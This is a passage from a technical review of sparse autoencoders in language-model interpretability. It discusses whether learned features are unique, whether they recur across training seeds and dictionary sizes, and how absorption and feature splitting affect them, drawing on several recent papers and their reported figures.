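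Their uniqueness theorem also requires z to be "K-rich". For every set of K atoms, the strengths that occur in real texts must not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces, so every set of K atoms must occur together, in many different proportions. Suppose another dictionary also satisfies the inequality and describes every activation exactly. It cannot use fewer than K directions per activation. If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the atomic dictionary, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them for some activation.

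The case K = 2 shows why. Activations built from atoms a₁ and a₂ fill a plane, and each must also be a combination of two of the rival's directions. The rival has only finitely many pairs of directions, so by richness one pair must span the same plane. The same holds for the plane of a₁ and a₃. These two planes meet in the line through a₁, and the rival's versions of them meet in a line through one of its directions, so the rival must contain a₁. Peng and colleagues also show that a rival using fewer than 2K directions at a time cannot be smaller, because each atom can be paired with a different rival direction. They used AI to complete the proofs and checked the theorems in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

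For almost every choice of atoms, a smaller dictionary would have to combine even more of its directions to represent some activations. In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer directions would need at least 309 of them for some activations.

The theorem does not cover rival dictionaries that have at least M directions and use more than K at a time. Such a dictionary could replace an atom with two directions that are always active together and sum to it. An SAE with too many latents and too high an L0 could therefore fit every activation exactly and still have the wrong dictionary.

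### Common atoms first

Nobody knows M, and SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. The second main result of Peng and colleagues, the recovery principle, concerns a dictionary with m < M directions whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The dictionary recovers every atom for which

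p_i ≥ C · T(m).

Here, an SAE recovers an atom if it has a latent that points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. A small SAE should therefore learn some of the most common atoms, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and has room for only a few words. The word "sidewalktree" lets them describe that scene in one word instead of two. But they then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, and separate words for the tree and the sidewalk would work better. The theorem therefore requires that no atom depend too heavily on the presence of another. It also assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that their strengths vary freely within a fixed range, and that the SAE uses the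 right K.

The guarantee is weak. If the atoms' frequencies fall off as 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only as √m. The constant C does not depend on m or M, but it grows extremely fast with K. With the proof's values, C exceeds 10^3000 for K = 32, so the condition could hold only if the atoms outside the top m practically never occurred. Simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect SAEs to find common atoms first, but it guarantees nothing about any SAE of realistic size. In tests on two embedding models, many latents did recur across dictionary sizes and datasets, as the principle predicts.

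Hierarchies break the requirement that atoms occur apart, because a text about dogs is always about animals. For families of one parent and two children, a third theorem shows that a large enough SAE still recovers when each feature is active, but it does not recover the children's directions. If the child c is never active without the parent p, then for any λ ≥ 0

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c) a_p + z_c (a_c − λa_p).

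With λ = 1, the "dog" vector becomes "dog minus animal", and the dictionary fits just as well with the same number of active latents. Both latents are active on the same inputs as before, although the strongest examples for "animal" shift towards texts about dogs. Steering the model with the "dog" latent would add a different vector than before.

### Measuring distinguishability

Hu and colleagues tried to measure how close real units come to the conditions for uniqueness. They call the ideal units representational atoms and score candidates on two measures. Fidelity is the explained variance. Stability is based on the coherence condition, but with quantiles in place of the worst case. For a fraction q, let K_q be the number of active latents that a fraction q of inputs do not exceed, and μ_q the cosine that a fraction q of pairs of directions do not exceed. Stability is the largest q for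 which

μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1).

The name is misleading, because this measures whether the directions within one dictionary can be told apart, not whether a second training run would find the same ones. The cosines use a rescaled inner product, based on the inverse covariance of the activations, because the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product.

Neurons had high fidelity but low stability. Public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were more stable but reconstructed less well, perhaps partly because their developers had trained them on different text. Hu and colleagues then trained their own SAEs, including a new design called BiJumpReLU, which gives each latent separate thresholds for positive and negative values. The table shows averages over six layers of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text.

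| SAE | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (public, about 65,000 latents) | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, K = 50 | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset, two of which involved image generators.

A theorem in the same paper is meant to explain why thresholds work. Suppose two atoms are active with strengths 2 and 1, and no two atoms overlap by more than 0.1. The latent for an inactive atom is then at most 0.3, while the latent for the weaker active atom is at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps exactly the right latents. But the weaker atom's latent can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 when its true strength is 1, so the reconstruction is not exact, contrary to the theorem. The proof also assumes that the SAE's weights are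 already the true atoms, so it does not show that training would find them.

The stability scores depend heavily on how many latents are active. With K = 50, about 37% of pairs of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would meet the limit of 0.010, so the TopK score of 39% is barely better than chance. Lowering K to 20 raised the score to 85%, but fidelity fell from 89% to 80%. Random directions would also score 99.8% if nearly every activation used eight or fewer of them. A score of 99.8% also doesn't establish uniqueness, because that requires every pair to meet the limit. With 221,000 latents, the remaining 0.2% is about 50 million pairs, and each latent belongs to nearly 500 of them.

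An SAE could also get perfect scores by memorising. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues described, each activation has its own latent, so K is 1. The limit on μ is then also 1, which any two distinct directions satisfy. The SAEs in the table that Hu and colleagues trained had about 221,000 latents for 300,000 activations per layer, so they could come close to this.

Memorising might also contribute to the correlation of 0.71 that Hu and colleagues found between a latent's stability and how consistent its meaning is. To score consistency, they took up to ten inputs that activated a latent and counted the largest group with a shared meaning. A latent that is active on only one input automatically gets a perfect score. One of their example latents, from an image generator, was active on patches of a single region in a single picture.

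They also compared latents with human concepts, using HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts tagged words with basic units of meaning called sememes. For each of 2,135 sememes, they searched every layer of a model for the latent whose activating words best matched the words tagged with that sememe. They scored each match by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's words that have the tag) and recall (the share of the tagged words that activate the latent). Across three models, the best latents had an average F1 of 0.31 to 0.35, with precision of 0.62 to 0.69 but recall of only 0.23 to 0.27. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single latent.

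Combining latents raised the average F1 to between 0.78 and 0.82, with an average of 54 to 62 latents per sememe. In Gemma 2 2B, "Malawi" took two latents, "morning" 40 and "bacteria" 109. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. The single-latent result is good evidence that a concept rarely has its own latent in these SAEs, since choosing the best latent across all layers should favour a match. The combinations are weaker evidence that atoms form concepts, because the SAEs had at least 143,000 latents per layer for about 123,000 words, and the search could combine up to 800 latents from any layers. With so many small groups of words to choose from, the search might also be able to assemble a list of unrelated words. Running it on random word lists would show how much of the match is due to the search.

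### A test with known features

Nobody can check whether an SAE has found the true dictionary for real activations, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations for which the postulate holds by construction. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with varying positive strengths. Features switched on independently. In the constant setting, each feature had a 0.625% probability of being active. In the variable setting, the probabilities ranged from about 6% down to about 1 in 300,000, to imitate the many rare features that SAEs find in practice.

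They gave the SAEs favorable settings, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they tested BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations instead of a fixed number for each activation, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. They measured recovery as the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

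| Setting | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 99.9% recovered | almost none |
| Variable | 43% recovered | 7–9% recovered |

In the constant setting, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, although the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67% of the variance. TopK recovered nearly the whole dictionary, so the data contained enough information to determine it, and the other designs failed for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

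In the variable setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so this score did not distinguish the design that found about five times as many features as the others. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which excludes only other dictionaries that fit exactly, but many wrong dictionaries can explain 71% of the variance.

The SAEs found almost only the most common features, as the recovery principle would predict. The failure looks worse when measured by the share of features missed than by the share of occurrences missed. Under the probabilities used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If TopK found exactly the most common ones, it missed more than half the dictionary but very few of the features present in a typical activation. It would still be a poor tool for finding a rare feature,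 such as a sign of deception.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations can only be harder because their features are correlated, but their test is more demanding than a real model in one respect. With 20 active features out of 3,200, K ln(M/K) is about 101, so the 100 dimensions are barely enough for sparse recovery even before any constant factor. With 50 active features out of 73,728 in Gemma 2 2B, the same ratio of features to dimensions, K ln(M/K) is about 365, well below the model's 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features the model has, so it is unclear whether the correlations matter more than the extra room. TopK's advantage may also be specific to the artificial data, as it did not carry over when the team compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real activations.

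### Do real activations meet the assumptions?

Richness is the least realistic assumption. With 4,096 atoms and K = 32, about 10^80 sets of atoms would each have to occur together. Many never will. For example, a token cannot be both Arabic script and part of a base64 string. Taken literally, the condition fails for any model with a limited context length, because such a model can receive only finitely many texts, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The proof would also work with a large enough finite variety of texts, but they would still have to include every set of K atoms.

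The number of active features presumably varies from text to text too, so no single K is right for all of them. The definition of an atom also differs between theories. Peng and colleagues allow only positive strengths, while a BiJumpReLU latent can be active in two opposite directions and might represent something different in each.

The postulate also requires each activation to be an exact sum of fixed directions. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained explained at least 65% of the variance with such sums, and Hu and colleagues' best SAEs, which were trained on the HowNet words, explained more than 99%. The remainder could come from imperfect training, rare atoms the SAE has not learned, or parts of the activation that are not sparse sums, and explained variance cannot distinguish between these causes.

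Proving that the dictionary would be unique if the postulate were true is not evidence that the postulate is true. Peng and colleagues say this, and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the premise. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle, much as some models arrange the days of the week. A TopK SAE with K = 1 and four latents at right angles would explain 82% of their variance, and would still explain 82% if we rotated all four directions by any angle. The SAE would return four directions, but which four would depend on the random seed.

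## Whether separate trainings find the same features

In the circle example, the SAE's four directions depend on the random seed, the number that fixes its starting weights. To test whether this also happens with real activations, researchers train several SAEs on the same data and change only the seed. The language model is identical each time, so a latent that appears in one run but not in another is hard to call the model's own unit. Finding a latent in both runs does not prove that it is the model's own unit, because a shared dataset or shared starting weights can also make two runs agree.

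### How researchers match latents

An SAE's latents have no natural order, so researchers comparing two dictionaries must first match the latents in one to those in the other. They usually compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions across the two dictionaries. They can then pair each latent with its nearest neighbour, or find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A in one dictionary has cosines of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y in the other, while latent B has 0.85 with X and 0.1 with Y. X is the nearest neighbour of both A and B, but the best one-to-one assignment pairs A with Y and B with X, because 0.8 + 0.85 is more than 0.9 + 0.1.

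The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching efficiently for thousands of latents. In practice, using one-to-one matching instead of nearest neighbours makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods gave almost identical sets of matched latents.

The threshold matters much more. Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never come that close. But matched latents can still differ substantially, since at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

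Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much a stricter criterion can change the result. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on small amounts of data and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, matching encoder and decoder directions separately.

| SAE and training tokens | Both matchings give the same partner (%) | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 (%) |
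|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |
| ReLU, 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |

The looser criterion can pair latents that have little in common. In one example with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, a latent for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. The stricter figures may also overstate agreement across seeds. In two of the three example pairs, both latents had the same index in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights.

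Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of latents recurred in all three of its runs for TopK SAEs at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) found less than 2% for the same layer of the same model. Jedryszek and Crook required the encoder directions to match too, but found less than 10% even on decoder directions alone. Their dictionaries were also twice as large. Lim and colleagues trained every SAE on the same data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match.

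### Agreement across seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025) started this debate with *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order each time. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same latent in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their latents, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

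Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of a run's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were not obviously noise. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run, with an alignment of just 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words.

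Gerasimov and colleagues looked at individual latents instead of whole dictionaries. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

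They then removed latents of each kind from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Since stable latents were also about five times as numerous, they accounted for most of what the SAE contributed. But these results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal in a few rare cases would barely affect them.

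Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions. Typical unstable latents responded to fragments such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word, while some stable ones responded to the phrase "so as to" or to reflexive pronouns. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones.

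Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no latents were stable across a wide range of thresholds, although automatically written descriptions could still score highly. This instability is good evidence that the trained model's stable latents reflect something it learned, rather than just the effect of running the same algorithm twice.

Unstable latents still shared structure across runs. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as those runs' own main directions did. Different SAEs may therefore describe the same region of activation space with different sets of directions. But the region's effective dimension was about 59–65% of the full space (compared with 80–81% for the stable latents). A region this large only loosely constrains the direction of any one latent.

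### Whether matched latents act alike

Two latents with similar decoder directions add similar vectors, but they could still be active on different inputs. Lim and colleagues checked this for their stable latents and found that matched latents tended to be active on the same inputs. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match in the other dictionary was practically zero.

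They also found that one can predict, without training a second SAE, which latents will recur. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. If we pick one stable and one unstable latent at random, the stable one is more crowded in about 82% of cases. Choosing by how often each latent is active identifies the stable one in only 61% of cases, where chance would be 50%.

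They had expected the opposite, thinking that every run would easily find an isolated direction and that a crowded region would leave more room for different solutions. A latent in a crowded region could simply have more chances of a match. But crowding did not predict matches when they randomly rotated the other dictionary, and the activations of matched pairs agreed best in the most crowded regions.

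Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, went further and compared what matched latents do to a network's output. The networks were two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, recorded the change δ in the output, and did the same for its match in an SAE with another seed, which gave a change δ′. The error was

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

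summed over the test images. A pair passed if this was at most 0.25. For example, a second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

| Model and layer | Latents active per token | Matched pairs that pass (%) | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12 | 59 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41 | 79 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 76 | 70 | 89 |

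No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used SAEs with random decoder directions. Pairs also failed whenever either cosine was 0.7 or less. The usual threshold therefore excludes only pairs that act differently, but many pairs above it still fail.

The geometry explains why. Let c be the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ the cosine between the latents' activation values across tokens, and r the ratio of the sizes of those values. At the layer where the SAE sits, the same error equals

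1 + r² − 2rcρ.

For given c and ρ, the error is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². For the error to be at most 0.25, cρ must therefore be at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the latents are active on exactly the same tokens. If ρ is 0.90, roughly the median that Lim and colleagues found, the decoder cosine must be at least 0.96. Li found that the error at the layer correctly predicted the result at the output for about 99% of pairs.

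The low pass rate for DINOv2's layer 6 may be largely due to the SAEs themselves. They had 552 of their 6,144 latents active on each token, far more than usual, and Li trained them on only 4,000 images. Nobody has published the same test at this scale for a language model.

### Agreement across sizes and datasets

Researchers can also change the size of the dictionary or the text it learns from. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from their recovery principle, which holds that SAEs find the most common atoms first. They tested the predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

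The first prediction was that many latents in a small dictionary would have matches in all larger ones. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of decoder directions for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing when latents were active, instead of their decoder directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as predicted.

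The second prediction was that SAEs trained on different data would share latents that are common in both datasets. One comparison was between Wikipedia-based datasets and others. Across all comparisons, pairs of SAEs shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually about 1%. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, because they must be at right angles and a small change in the data can rotate many of them. Cluster centres would have been a harder baseline, since any method that groups similar texts might find the same common topics in both datasets.

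The third prediction was that a broad latent that disappears as dictionaries grow would return in much larger ones. In the smallest dictionary for the Gemini model, the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of test words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in a dictionary of 2,048 latents and rose back to 95% in the largest. But Peng and colleagues had also raised k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. When they gave the small dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip disappeared. The broad latent's return is therefore better evidence that k was too low in the smaller dictionaries than that they lacked room for it.

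It is unclear whether these results carry over to activations inside a generative model. An embedding summarises a whole text, and people usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, so the angles between them have a definite use. An activation belongs to one token at one layer and must hold the information that later layers use to predict the next tokens. The training objective does not single out the ordinary inner product for comparing activations. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step.

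In generative models, Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their latents across seeds. This need not conflict with the result from Peng and colleagues, who measured how much of a small dictionary survives in larger ones, whereas Paulo and Belrose measured how much of a large dictionary recurs in another of the same size. If large dictionaries add many rare latents that differ between runs, the proportion shared can fall while the number shared rises. For example, 30% of the 131,000 latents for Llama is about 39,000, and 42% of the 32,768 for Pythia is about 14,000, although these come from different models.

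### Does disagreement count against real units?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model truly uses. Peng and colleagues suggest instead that the units are real and that each SAE recovers only some of them.

Disagreement between runs doesn't settle this by itself, because runs can also disagree when real units exist. In the artificial data described earlier, TopK SAEs found only 43% of the true features when these differed in frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues built another example with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 nearly every time, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Real activations could contain many such planes, and the latents would be unstable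 whether a plane held several features that an SAE can't separate or a single two-dimensional quantity with no preferred directions, like the circle.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, two SAEs trained on different amounts of it will end up with the same latents if training reaches the best solution and all best solutions share the same latents. If the runs still disagree, at least one condition must have failed. Training may miss the best solution because it has many local optima. Paulo and Belrose add in the 2026 conference version of their paper that TopK may make this worse, because a tiny change in an activation can switch a latent on or off.

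Some of the disagreement comes from stopping training too early. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* examined a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. A good reconstruction score therefore does not show that the latents have settled. Longer training does not seem to remove the disagreement entirely, however. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

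The evidence is mixed on whether unstable latents are mostly rare, as we would expect if SAEs recovered the most common units first. Unstable latents were active less often on average in GPT-2, but frequency was a weak predictor of stability in Lim and colleagues' study. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents that were active more often than latents with a match in every run.

An unmatched latent may instead be split across several latents in the other SAE. Li tested this by fitting a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE to the contribution of the first latent. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs passed. A fixed combination of latents therefore explains very few of the missing latents, at least in these image models.

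The instability does not settle whether a network has real units, but it is strong evidence against treating an arbitrary latent from a single SAE as one. The stable latents are better candidates, although they could also be mixtures that every run learns. Peng and colleagues suggest that clusters of similar directions arise when latents combine a shared component, such as a region, with a more specific one, such as a landmark. Lim and colleagues found that the stable latents are mostly in such clusters. If this explanation also holds for generative models, many of the most reproducible latents would be divisible.

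### Training changes that raise agreement

How much separate trainings agree depends heavily on the sparsity rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance (%) | Stable latents (%) | Unstable latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
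| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The ReLU design was the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. Its stability might come from the L1 penalty, which penalizes total activation and so could push every run toward the same combination of latents, whether or not the network uses that combination. Choosing the k with the highest agreement between runs is risky for a similar reason. A low k gave more stable latents here, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that too low a k makes SAEs learn mixtures of features.

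Jedryszek and Crook instead added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Among latents still in use, the share that matched across seeds under the strict criterion rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 with k = 40, so the number of shared latents rose only from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare it with an ordinary SAE of that size. With the penalty, steering with a latent succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. This improvement is more informative than the increased agreement across seeds because the penalty doesn't directly reward successful steering. However, the comparison left out 115 of the 300 sampled latents because they had no usable description.

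Agreement between runs is weak evidence if the method itself pushes them towards the same features. Archetypal SAEs restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of data points, and their designers reported that this made them more stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributed the stability instead to starting every run from the same cluster centres. An ordinary TopK SAE started from these centres had an instability score of 0.068 on an image model, compared with 0.433 from random starting points and 0.243 for the full archetypal SAE. The three ranked in the same order on Pythia-160M. Runs can also share a starting point by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its first Gemma Scope collection had the same random seed, which may explain why another team found it easy to match latents between layers.

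Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. Its high agreement is unsurprising, since they had selected for it, but after brief training it also explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Reproducible latents are therefore enough for good reconstruction, at least when one can choose them from many runs. However, some of them became less reproducible during the extra training, so the reconstruction loss does not reliably favour reproducible latents.

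A better way of finding the latents' values could raise agreement by bringing each dictionary closer to the true directions. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder's single calculation with a separate optimisation for each activation. On 16 kinds of artificial data, where the true directions were known, their method recovered both the dictionary and the latents' values almost perfectly. On real image and language models, its dictionaries agreed 17.6% better across seeds than the average of six SAE designs, and its values agreed 35.9% better. Real models have no known true directions to check these results against, but the random-weights test that Gerasimov and colleagues used could show how much of the agreement comes from the method itself.

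## Whether a feature is one indivisible direction

Latents that every training run finds could still be mixtures of several features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where "atomic" means that no unit breaks into smaller ones. A "blue square" latent would not be atomic because it breaks into "blue" and "square". An SAE also gives each latent only one direction, so a latent has to make sense on its own. A latent for one section of a circle would fail as a unit because it means little without the latents for the other sections.

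### Splitting and combination

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one latent from a smaller dictionary with several more specific ones, as with the base64 latents described earlier. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar pair in one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". To detect such pairs, they train a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, counting a split whenever one more latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splits like this cause little trouble for someone labelling latents, since both are easy to find, but they leave it unclear whether the network has one "L" variable or two.

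A larger dictionary can also combine features that were separate in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a network has six perpendicular directions of length one, one for each colour and shape. The activation for a blue square is the "blue" vector plus the "square" vector, so each activation has a squared length of 2. A dictionary can store the six attributes and use two latents per activation, or store the nine combinations and use one latent per activation. The table gives the average squared error if all nine combinations are equally common and the decoder adds no constant.

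| Latents | Active at once | What the latents represent | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | Three colours, three shapes | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | Three colours, three shapes | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | For each colour, one shape and a blend of the other two | 0.33 |
| 9 | 1 | Nine combinations | 0 |

With six latents, the SAE learns the attributes if it can use two at a time, but mixtures work better if it can use only one. With nine latents and a limit of two, a dictionary of attributes and a dictionary of combinations both fit perfectly, so TopK favours neither. An L1 penalty favours combinations, because one latent at strength 1.41 is penalised less than two at strength 1. A small dictionary favours attributes, because ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents as attributes but 100 as combinations. A large dictionary with a low L0 is therefore most likely to store combinations, even when colour and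 shape are unrelated.

The nine-latent dictionary is exact only because each colour and shape always has the same strength. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied separately, their sums would fill part of a plane, and one direction could not reproduce them. The uniqueness theorem described earlier assumes this kind of variation, so it does not apply to features that are simply present or absent.

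*Tree SAE* (2026) measures combination by the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour. In the example, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5, while the six attributes all have cosines of zero.

### Absorption

Combining features in one latent does more damage when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can include the "starts with S" direction in its latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

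They first produced it in artificial data with four perpendicular features. One was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second feature occur only when the first was present. After this change, the first latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent pointed along the sum of the two features. This lowers the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 without worsening reconstruction, so training with a sparsity penalty favors it.

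For a test on real models, "A is for Absorption" prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of a word and trained a linear probe to read that letter from the word's activation. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, latent 1085 activated, which responds to variants of "short". Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times latent 6510's usual level, so it added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does.

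Setting latent 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other latent. When the team first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the model was using the S information, which the SAE had stored in the latent for "short". A person who labelled latent 6510 "starts with S" would not know about this exception.

Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in sparser and wider dictionaries, although Peng and colleagues predict that the general latents reappear in sufficiently large ones. The reported rates are probably too low, because a case counts only if the usual latents do not activate at all and a single other latent dominates the effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures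 partial absorption, in which the usual latents supply only some of the letter's strength.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues compare SAEs of different sizes by moving latents between them, a method they call SAE stitching. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents some information twice, so the new latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they predict the outcome from the cosine similarity between the new latent and the nearest latent in the smaller SAE, using a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2.

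The comparison covered eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. In the second smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 above its usual level, while the second smallest's was 0.29 above.

Novel latents show that the smaller dictionary is incomplete, which is consistent with real units, since an SAE with fewer latents than the network has features must leave some out. Real units are harder to reconcile with the finding that some latents in larger SAEs each closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

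Leask and colleagues looked for such parts by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. We would expect such latents to contain first-letter parts if they had absorbed first-letter features.

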